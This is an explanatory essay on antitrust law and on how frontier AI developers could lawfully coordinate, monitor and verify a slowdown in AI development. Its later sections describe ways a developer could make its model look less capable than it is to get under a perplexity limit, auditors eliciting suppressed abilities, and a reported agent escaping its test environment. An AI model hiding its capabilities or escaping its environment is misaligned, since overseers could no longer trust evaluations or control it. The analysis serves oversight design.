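Under the settlement, Agri Stats must stop sharing sales reports and other unpublished price information. It may still report most production, cost and labour data, but only as averages for the industry or for quarters of it, without naming the participants. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and data that reflect a production decision must be released at least 90 days after that decision. Agri Stats must sell nearly all the reports to anyone interested, on fair terms. A monitor will oversee the company for up to seven years.

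These terms are looser than the old safety zone in one respect. A statistic that covers at least half of a meat segment's sales needs data from only three processors, and one of them may supply up to 70%. The settlement still needs a judge's final approval, but Agri Stats has had to follow its terms since May under an interim court order.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged that the company used private lease data from landlords to advise their competitors. In a November 2025 settlement, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and to train its software on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It also had to stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and change features that limited price cuts, according to the Justice Department.

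Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government was still defending the deal in court in May. A later decree published by the Justice Department refers to the RealPage judgment as entered, which suggests that the judge approved the deal.

Both companies were intermediaries, so sending data through an outsider does not make an exchange lawful. Auditing the data can make an exchange riskier. The Justice Department lists reliability as a risk factor because competitors act on figures they trust.

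### European law

EU law bans agreements that restrict competition *by object*, which are harmful enough by nature that an authority can condemn them without proving their effects. It also bans agreements that an authority can prove have harmful effects. An exchange of information can fall into either group even if it isn't part of a cartel, so European companies may be found to have broken the law without the evidence of harm that an American court would require.

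In the leading early case, eight tractor manufacturers and importers with almost 90% of the British market received data from the official registration forms for new tractors. The data showed how many tractors each competitor had sold, by model and by small local area, but not at what price. The European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in *John Deere v Commission* (1998). Because the market was so concentrated, the figures revealed any competitor's gains almost at once and let the members respond. They also exposed newcomers, which had to choose between joining the exchange and doing without the data. The Commission did not object to company figures more than a year old.

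The tractor makers had nearly perfect data for applying Stigler's test of lost customers. Their case matters for AI because it shows that an information exchange can be illegal even if it doesn't include prices.

In June 2001, representatives of five Dutch mobile phone operators met and discussed cutting dealers' commissions from about September. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU court ruled that a single meeting can be enough for an infringement, and that an exchange is unlawful by object if it can remove uncertainty about when and how competitors will change their conduct. It made no difference that the commissions were not consumer prices. A company that stays in the market is presumed to have used what it heard unless it proves otherwise.

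The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines turn these rulings into practical advice. Under them, an exchange may be a restriction by object if it covers future prices, current or future production capacity, commercial strategy, or future product features that matter to consumers. The guidelines set no fixed age at which data become harmless, because that depends on how fast the market changes. To reduce the risk, companies can use an independent third party or a "clean team", a small group who have no part in commercial decisions and must keep what they see confidential.

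In *Banco BPN* (2024), the same court considered an exchange between 14 banks in Portugal. The banks had shared their loan volumes and their current and planned terms for mortgages and other loans for more than a decade. The court held that an exchange of information can be a restriction by object even if it supports no other agreement, and that sharing planned changes to the interest margin on loans could be such a restriction. The banks did not have to pay their fines, because a Lisbon appeal court decided in 2025 that the Portuguese authority had run out of time.

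### Why the best data for monitoring are the riskiest

Keeping a pact's data safe for antitrust purposes makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose that five developers each normally use 100 units of computing power a month for training, with a standard deviation of 10, and one secretly uses 130. In that developer's own figures, the excess is three standard deviations, which would happen by chance about one month in 740.

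If the developers see only the total, an honest developer can subtract its own use, but the other four's combined use normally averages 400 units with a standard deviation of 20. An extra 30 units is one and a half standard deviations, and an excess at least that large happens by chance about one month in 15. The honest developer also cannot tell from the total who used the extra computing power.

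Old data can also reveal cheating too late to deter it. In the repeated game with five equal firms, a δ of 0.99 and a 5% monthly chance that the contest ends, cheating is profitable if it stays hidden for more than three months. Under the old safety zone, a developer that began cheating on January 1 would have had four months before its January data could be shared, because the full month's data would not have been more than three months old until May. Under the Agri Stats terms, January's figures could appear on March 1, but a January 1 decision to produce more would have to stay out of the reports until about April 1, leaving no time to investigate or respond before the three months ran out.

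Whether three-month-old data counts as old also depends on what it describes. Sales figures for a released AI model may be out of date after three months, but a training run that began three months ago may still be under way. The Justice Department makes a similar point about contracts that companies renew only once or twice a year, whose prices can still be current after several months.

The conflict is less severe if an evaluator sees the current, detailed figures but the competitors do not. The safety zone, the Agri Stats settlement and the European guidelines all mainly address what reaches competitors. An evaluator could examine daily records and tell the other developers only whether a company had complied. Under the AC-Treuhand ruling, an evaluator in Europe would still share liability if the underlying agreement turned out to be illegal.

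### What AI developers could exchange

**Incident reports** are the easiest case. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the data are usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. A report on how an agent escaped its test environment is similar, and other developers need it quickly to check their own systems. But such a report may also reveal commercial secrets. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, gave its rivals information about its unreleased research model. A report for competitors could describe the failure and the repair but omit the model's capabilities and the company's plans for it.

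Incident reports are also harder to publish safely than meat prices. A senior official quoted by the Justice Department called it "a significant red flag" when companies share information with close competitors but consider it too sensitive for the wider market. For Agri Stats, the remedy was to let everyone buy the reports. Publishing a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards would help attackers, so developers would need to document why they kept the details private and publish whatever they safely could.

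**Evaluation results** carry little risk once a model is on the market, because rivals can test it themselves. But detailed coding or biology scores for an unreleased model show competitors what the next product will do, and future product features are on the European Commission's list. Monitors of a capability ceiling only need to know whether the model is above it, so an evaluator could keep the scores confidential and report only a pass or a failure, as long as the report on a model just below the ceiling didn't include enough detail to reveal its score.

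**Release dates** are the least useful information to a pact relative to the legal risk of sharing them. A company may announce a date to the public, but telling only its competitors removes their uncertainty about when it will act, much as the Dutch operators' exchange did. Each rival could then delay its own model without fear of losing customers. Sharing the date adds almost nothing to monitoring, because everyone sees a release when it happens. If a rule requires a safety test before release, only the evaluator needs advance notice.

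Training schedules are the hardest information to share under antitrust law. Monitors of a pact that limits the pace of AI development must detect a large training run while there is still time to respond, so they need to know when each developer plans to train and how much computing power it will use. An antitrust lawyer would see this information as the current and future production plans of named companies in a concentrated market. Competitors could also use the schedules to choose the best moment to speed up.

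Even if an evaluator again kept the schedules to itself and reported only that every developer had stayed within its limit, the report would give each developer the reassurance that the Sanderson executive took from Agri Stats. Averaging or delaying the data would not remove that effect, because the purpose of monitoring a pact is to reassure its members. The legality of exchanging information about training schedules therefore depends largely on whether the developers may agree to the limit at all.

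## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow AI development

If two quarries agree to dig a fifth less gravel, its price will rise even if they never discuss prices, because gravel will be scarcer. American judges therefore treat an agreement to restrict output much like one to fix prices, and they normally hold both illegal per se, whatever the reasons. Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development could fall under the same rule, since it is in form an agreement among direct competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

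### Which test a court would apply

A slowdown differs somewhat from the quarries' agreement because a developer that takes longer over its next model can still sell as much use of its current one as customers want. Customers lose improvements rather than quantity. This difference gives developers a reason to ask a court to apply the rule of reason, but it would not make the agreement lawful, because antitrust law also protects competition over quality and innovation.

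Defenders of an agreement to slow AI development could also argue that courts have no experience with such agreements. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar way of licensing music. But three years later, in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society*, it held that an agreement among doctors on maximum fees was illegal per se, and rejected the argument that the rule must be justified anew for each industry.

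Courts may also apply the rule of reason when a product depends on cooperation among competitors. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football because teams cannot offer a competition without agreeing on some rules, but it still found the limits unlawful. AI developers could less easily use this argument, since they already make models without such an agreement.

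The developers' best argument is probably that the delay is *ancillary*, meaning reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. If five developers tested their models together for dangerous biological abilities, and each held its model back for the two weeks of the test, they could argue that the test required the delay. It would be much harder to argue that a joint project required a year without training.

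### The safety defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a code of ethics that forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. The justices reasoned that Congress had already settled that competition benefits the public, so a defendant could not win by arguing that competition was harmful. They added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

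Suppose that a slowdown costs subscribers $2 billion in delayed improvements and prevents $9 billion in expected harm, of which $1 billion would have fallen on subscribers. The slowdown is worthwhile for society as a whole. But a judge who considers only the market for AI models would count at most the $1 billion, as an improvement in the product's quality, and would find that the agreement left customers worse off.

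Felstead suggested that courts might be more lenient towards AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. This distinguishes AI development from most antitrust cases, but less clearly from the 1978 engineers' case, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The developers would have to argue that the far greater scale of the danger justifies a different rule, and the 1978 opinion offers little support for that argument.

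Lower courts have sometimes been more flexible. *United States v. Brown University* (1993) concerned elite universities that had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to take seriously the universities' claim that the agreement opened places to poorer students. But in 2021, in another case about college sports, the Supreme Court again refused to give special treatment to restraints that serve social goals.

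Standard-setting is a more promising reply. Competitors often agree on safety standards, and courts usually judge these agreements under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court noted in the engineers' case that courts had upheld some restraints related to product safety if they did not harm competition. The legal treatment depends on how the standard is set. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Court upheld the plastic maker's verdict against one of them. It explained that private standards deserve lenient treatment when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing the result.

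An agreement that every model must pass a published test before release looks like a safety standard, but an agreed cap on how much each developer may improve its models each year looks like a quota, even if the developers call it a standard.

### Two cases against car makers

Competitors have agreed to hold back technology before, and authorities have pursued them for it. In the 1950s American car makers announced a joint effort against smog and agreed to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that the companies had used this cooperation to keep any of them from getting ahead. According to the government, they had agreed to introduce new devices only on common dates. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the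 1967 models. The state then approved devices from outside manufacturers, and the car makers fitted controls to their 1966 models.

The case ended that autumn in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The companies admitted nothing, but the decree required them to stop restraining one another's work on pollution controls and to license their existing patents free of charge. No court ruled on whether the alleged agreement was illegal per se.

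The European Commission went further in 2021, when it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for restricting competition in diesel emissions technology. They and Daimler had held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The three companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that for more than five years they also avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It treated this as a restriction by object, in its first cartel decision based purely on technical development. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks.

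In both cases the companies held back technology that protected the public, whereas an AI pact would hold back technology that the pact's supporters consider dangerous. This difference weakens the comparison as an argument against a pact, but the cases still show that authorities may treat an agreement about the timing or quality of technology as a cartel even if nobody discusses prices. They also show how a joint safety programme can become a promise not to do better than rivals. AI developers could reduce that risk by agreeing on minimum safeguards and leaving every company free to exceed them.

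### How the design of a pause changes the risk

In a longer paper, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compared the legal risks of several kinds of pause. The starting point was a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They resume only after someone has investigated the danger and put adequate safeguards in place. The scheme has four versions:

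- **Voluntary pauses.** Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This raises little concern, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements.
- **A shared auditor.** Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failed test, even if the model belongs to a rival. Felstead considered this more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. But one company's failure would still stop another company's work.
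- **A binding agreement among developers.** They promise one another to pause. This carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation.
- **A legal requirement.** Developers that pause because the law compels them to do not violate antitrust law.

Signing separate contracts with a shared auditor would give AI developers only limited protection from antitrust liability. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, even though each had signed its own contract with Apple. The publishers knew that the plan depended on the others signing too, and AI developers using a shared auditor would know the same about their arrangement.

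A developer that offers to pause if its rivals do the same is also in a less certain legal position than one that pauses unconditionally. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over what it considered a public invitation to a competitor to end a price war. Valassis had made the offer on a conference call with investors, and the FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the law the FTC used, so only the agency could bring such a case against an AI developer.

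The features that make a pause credible also create legal risk. As Felstead pointed out, commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defectors all help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but it would also be harder to monitor, and a developer could depart from it without clearly violating its terms.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

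On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for Northern California and asked to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, which, as Fortune reported, would reduce the value of a subscription. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding alone to slow down, and they accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

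*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's September 12 essay as an offer and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as acceptance. On September 14, Altman said that OpenAI could start work without a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

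An agreement can be illegal even if the companies make it in public, but a company can welcome an idea without committing to it. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors alone is not enough. Lehane's remark may be the plaintiffs' most useful evidence because it shows direct contact, but it does not show that the companies discussed a limit on pace or mention SpaceXAI.

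A lawsuit against four U.S. airlines suggests the plaintiffs have a chance of getting past this first stage. Passengers alleged that the airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats they offered, and relied partly on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline". A judge allowed the case to proceed in 2016. But those passengers could also point to years of restrained growth, while the AI subscribers sued within a week of the essay.

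The *Buist* plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, but a company that asks whether something is lawful may equally be trying to obey the law. Competitors have a long-established right to jointly ask the government for laws that would restrict competition, and this right protects much of what the July employee statement requested.

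The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for six months, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. Any one of the four companies could have to pay the whole amount. To win anything, the subscribers would have to prove that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions less valuable. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court had not certified a class by October 3, and no ruling on the merits appears to have followed by early December.

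### The request for a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. A waiver for conversations would not by itself make it lawful to agree on a limit. AI companies appear to have sought more than such a waiver. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

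The administration suspects the companies of "moat-digging," or seeking protection from competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has questioned their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao share that doubt. The critics' concern is reasonable even without proof of a hidden motive, because an antitrust exemption broad enough to cover any slowdown would also cover one the companies agreed on for profit.

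Members of Congress have disagreed about whether to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. But according to Huamani, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

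Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred agency guidance because it is easier to change than a statute, but cited the engineers' case in doubting that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all. Others thought the rule of reason could already accommodate legitimate cooperation. Miller similarly argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

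### Routes to legal protection

The existing routes differ in whom they protect developers from and in how much of a pact they could cover:

| Route | Who has to act | Protection | Could it cover a limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The department says it does not intend to sue | Yes, but others could still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The developers, by notifying the agencies | Rule of reason and no triple damages | Probably not |
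| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | President and attorney general | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Possibly, but this would be a new use |
| Federal law that compels a slowdown | Congress | Compliance is not a conspiracy | Yes |
| State policy with active supervision | A state | Immunity from federal antitrust law | In principle |

Business review letters are the quickest option if the Justice Department is willing. During the pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests within a week, and it told six drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share limited information about making antibody treatments. But that plan was meant to speed up production, so it is a poor precedent for a slowdown. The department can also change its mind, and a letter does not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

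The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies also face only single damages. Felstead thought the act would probably cover joint tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour in models, and shared measures of how well models withstand attacks. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a member's products, so an agreement to pause development may fall outside it. Felstead proposed an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. The act also protects organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in their work.

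The Defense Production Act offers broader protection. The president can approve a voluntary agreement among companies to deal with a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the companies gain an antitrust defence only for actions within the agreement's scope. Governments have used such agreements mainly to secure supplies, including tanker capacity and medical equipment. An agreement to slow AI development would also need approval from an administration that regards the developers' request as an attempt to keep out competitors.

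Felstead thinks a **federal law that compels the conduct** would be the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. It would protect only what it required, so it would not cover developers that privately agreed to go more slowly than the law demanded.

Encouragement from officials does not make an agreement among competitors lawful. After the National Recovery Administration's codes ended, large oil companies kept buying surplus gasoline to support its price, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that tacit approval would not have given them immunity. By the same reasoning, President Trump's signature on the White House Accord does not exempt the AI companies from antitrust law.

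A state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law under the test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers to file resale prices and forbade wholesalers to charge less. The Supreme Court asked whether the restraint was a clearly expressed state policy and whether the state actively supervised it. The policy was clear, but California neither set the prices nor checked whether they were reasonable, so the scheme failed the test.

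Later rulings made the second requirement stricter. The supervisor must examine the substance of private decisions, have the power to reject them, and not be a competitor in the market. If developers ran their own standards body under a state law, a state official would have to review the limits that body set. In September, state lawmakers sent a letter urging developers to create a pacing framework. The letter meets neither requirement, because it is not a law and provides for no supervision.

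### The European exemption

None of these American routes would protect a pact from European competition law, which has its own exemption. Under Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
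3. It contains no restrictions beyond those the benefit requires.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, and must prove it if someone challenges them. The most encouraging precedent for AI developers is the European Commission's 1999 decision to exempt an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and the Commission also counted the benefit to society of less pollution.

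The Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements are more cautious, counting benefits to society only if the consumers harmed by the restriction are among those who benefit and their share makes up for what they lose. In the earlier example, subscribers would receive $1 billion of the $9 billion benefit but lose $2 billion, so the slowdown would fail this condition too. Developers would have a stronger case if nearly everyone the pact protected also used their models.

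AI developers would also have to meet the fourth condition. The washing machine makers accounted for nearly all European sales, but they still competed on price, brand and features. AI developers under a capability ceiling could compete on price, speed and reliability. Whether that would be enough depends on how much their customers care about having the most capable model.

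## What a monitoring scheme for AI developers could take from cartels

The lysine producers agreed to limit how many tons each would sell, and anyone who saw a company's sales records could check its total. Even if the law allowed AI developers to agree on limits, they would have no unit as simple as tons. They would have to choose promises that someone can check, and decide who checks them, who sees the results and what happens when a result looks wrong.

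### What the developers promise

The proposals of 2026 contain four kinds of pledge, and each has a rough counterpart in a cartel:

| AI pledge | Cartel counterpart | What rivals can see for themselves | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release above a capability threshold | List price | The released model, which they can test | Stronger models that the developer uses internally |
| A limit on the rate of improvement | Output quota | Jumps from one release to the next | Progress between releases |
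| Admission of evaluators | Auditor | Whether evaluators are there and what they publish | Whether the developer has shown them everything |
| Incident reports | Sales report | Incidents that harm outsiders | Incidents that stay inside the company |

A release threshold is the easiest of these to check, but like the Danish concrete makers' list prices, it doesn't cover what happens in private. A limit on the rate of improvement would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Rivals can't observe those models, though, so the limit would be of little use unless developers also let evaluators in.

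AI developers already exercise some restraint that their rivals can't observe. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Their essay named no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A rival deciding whether to slow down in return had only OpenAI's word that the pause had happened.

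### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

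A model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. To measure perplexity, testers give the pretrained model text that it has never seen and record the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

**loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss**

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. The Rupture Brief reported that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had reached about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, or to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 37% and 47% for the right token.

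Pretraining loss is still a useful test of AI, unlike most others, which have become too easy. It also alerted outsiders to a recent acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

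Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, which pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

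| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 are more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have left the company free to develop its reasoning models.

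Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 index points a year, against 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for frontier developers, a limit on perplexity would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The reduction would probably be smaller, because developers that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, including reinforcement learning. Kaplan's third objection is that this shift towards reinforcement learning may itself be dangerous.

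### What counts towards the limit

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer can change its score without changing what its model can do. Under a limit on perplexity, a developer wants its model to look worse than it is, just as an oil exporter with a quota wants its output to look smaller than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

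Auditors would notice that trick. They would have more trouble with changes that have an innocent explanation, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the values of −ln p add up to 300 for each. If one model divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2. That gap is nearly as large as OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models that solved open problems. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did. But a developer might also train its model to predict several tokens at once, and then the parties would have to agree on what the score means.

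Barrels of oil are much easier to define than AI training, but how to count them can still be disputed, as it was when Saudi Arabia left stored oil out of its count. AI developers could similarly argue about whether a new stage of training counts as pretraining. They also currently measure loss on their own private code, so only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a common test set. It would have to stay secret, since a developer that knew the texts could train its model to do badly on them. Auditors would also need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had suppressed.

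Even an honest developer would keep discovering better training methods that it was not allowed to use. It could use them all at once if the pact ended or if it broke the pact. This would tempt it to cheat, as spare oil capacity tempts OPEC's members. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour a limit on perplexity, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would give more time and the developers could later extend it to other stages of training.

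### Ceilings and speed limits

The usual alternative to perplexity is an index that combines many tests. Anthropic uses a version of the one described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Models can therefore be placed on one scale even if they have not all been run on the same tests.

An index captures the gains from reinforcement learning, but it is a poor measure of how fast models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's index to estimate the company's rate of progress. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

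If a pact had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier speed, the main estimate would have shown a breach, but the estimate with other developers' models would have shown compliance. The calculation also needed about a year of scores, so a developer that sped up in January might gain most of its lead before anyone could measure the change.

Test scores also put models in order without showing how far apart they are, as *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out. A gain of five points may be trivial at one level and transformative at another. A series of ceilings, each with safeguards that a developer must have in place before going higher, would therefore be easier to monitor than a limit on the speed of progress, because a ceiling only needs the order to be right, while a speed limit needs steps of equal size. Pachocki's proposal has this form, whatever the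 faults of perplexity as the measure.

Ceilings still produce disputes when a developer is close to the limit. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report called it plausible that the true factor was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Such disputes can arise without dishonesty, so a pact needs a rule for them in advance, for example that a developer must act as if it has reached a limit once the evaluator's range of estimates includes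 that limit.

According to oaoage, Kaplan would use several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving. Cheating on several measures is harder than cheating on one, but each added measure is another chance of a false alarm.

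### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has made more progress on this than on any other part of the plan. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them.

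On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six people received equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive details.

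METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about eleven weeks of work inside the company, between mid-August and late October, by the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. The report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, which is more than a company's own auditor usually offers. But a rival deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement would have to trust METR's verdict. A second evaluator with the same access could check that verdict without exposing the evidence.

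Karpf thinks the comparison with banks fails because governments require bank supervision and can impose severe fines, while Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn a fraction of that may apply for jobs at the company they are assessing. If they earn as much from Anthropic's investors, they may become as compliant as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

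METR has partly solved the funding problem. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of the company's models, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still has no power to punish developers. The auditors in the citric acid cartel could not fine anyone either, but the members acted on the figures the auditors checked. An evaluator doesn't need the power to punish as long as somebody has it, and at present nobody does. Amodei's November outline would write embedded evaluators into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the president also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could act on evaluators' findings if Congress gave it the power to impose penalties.

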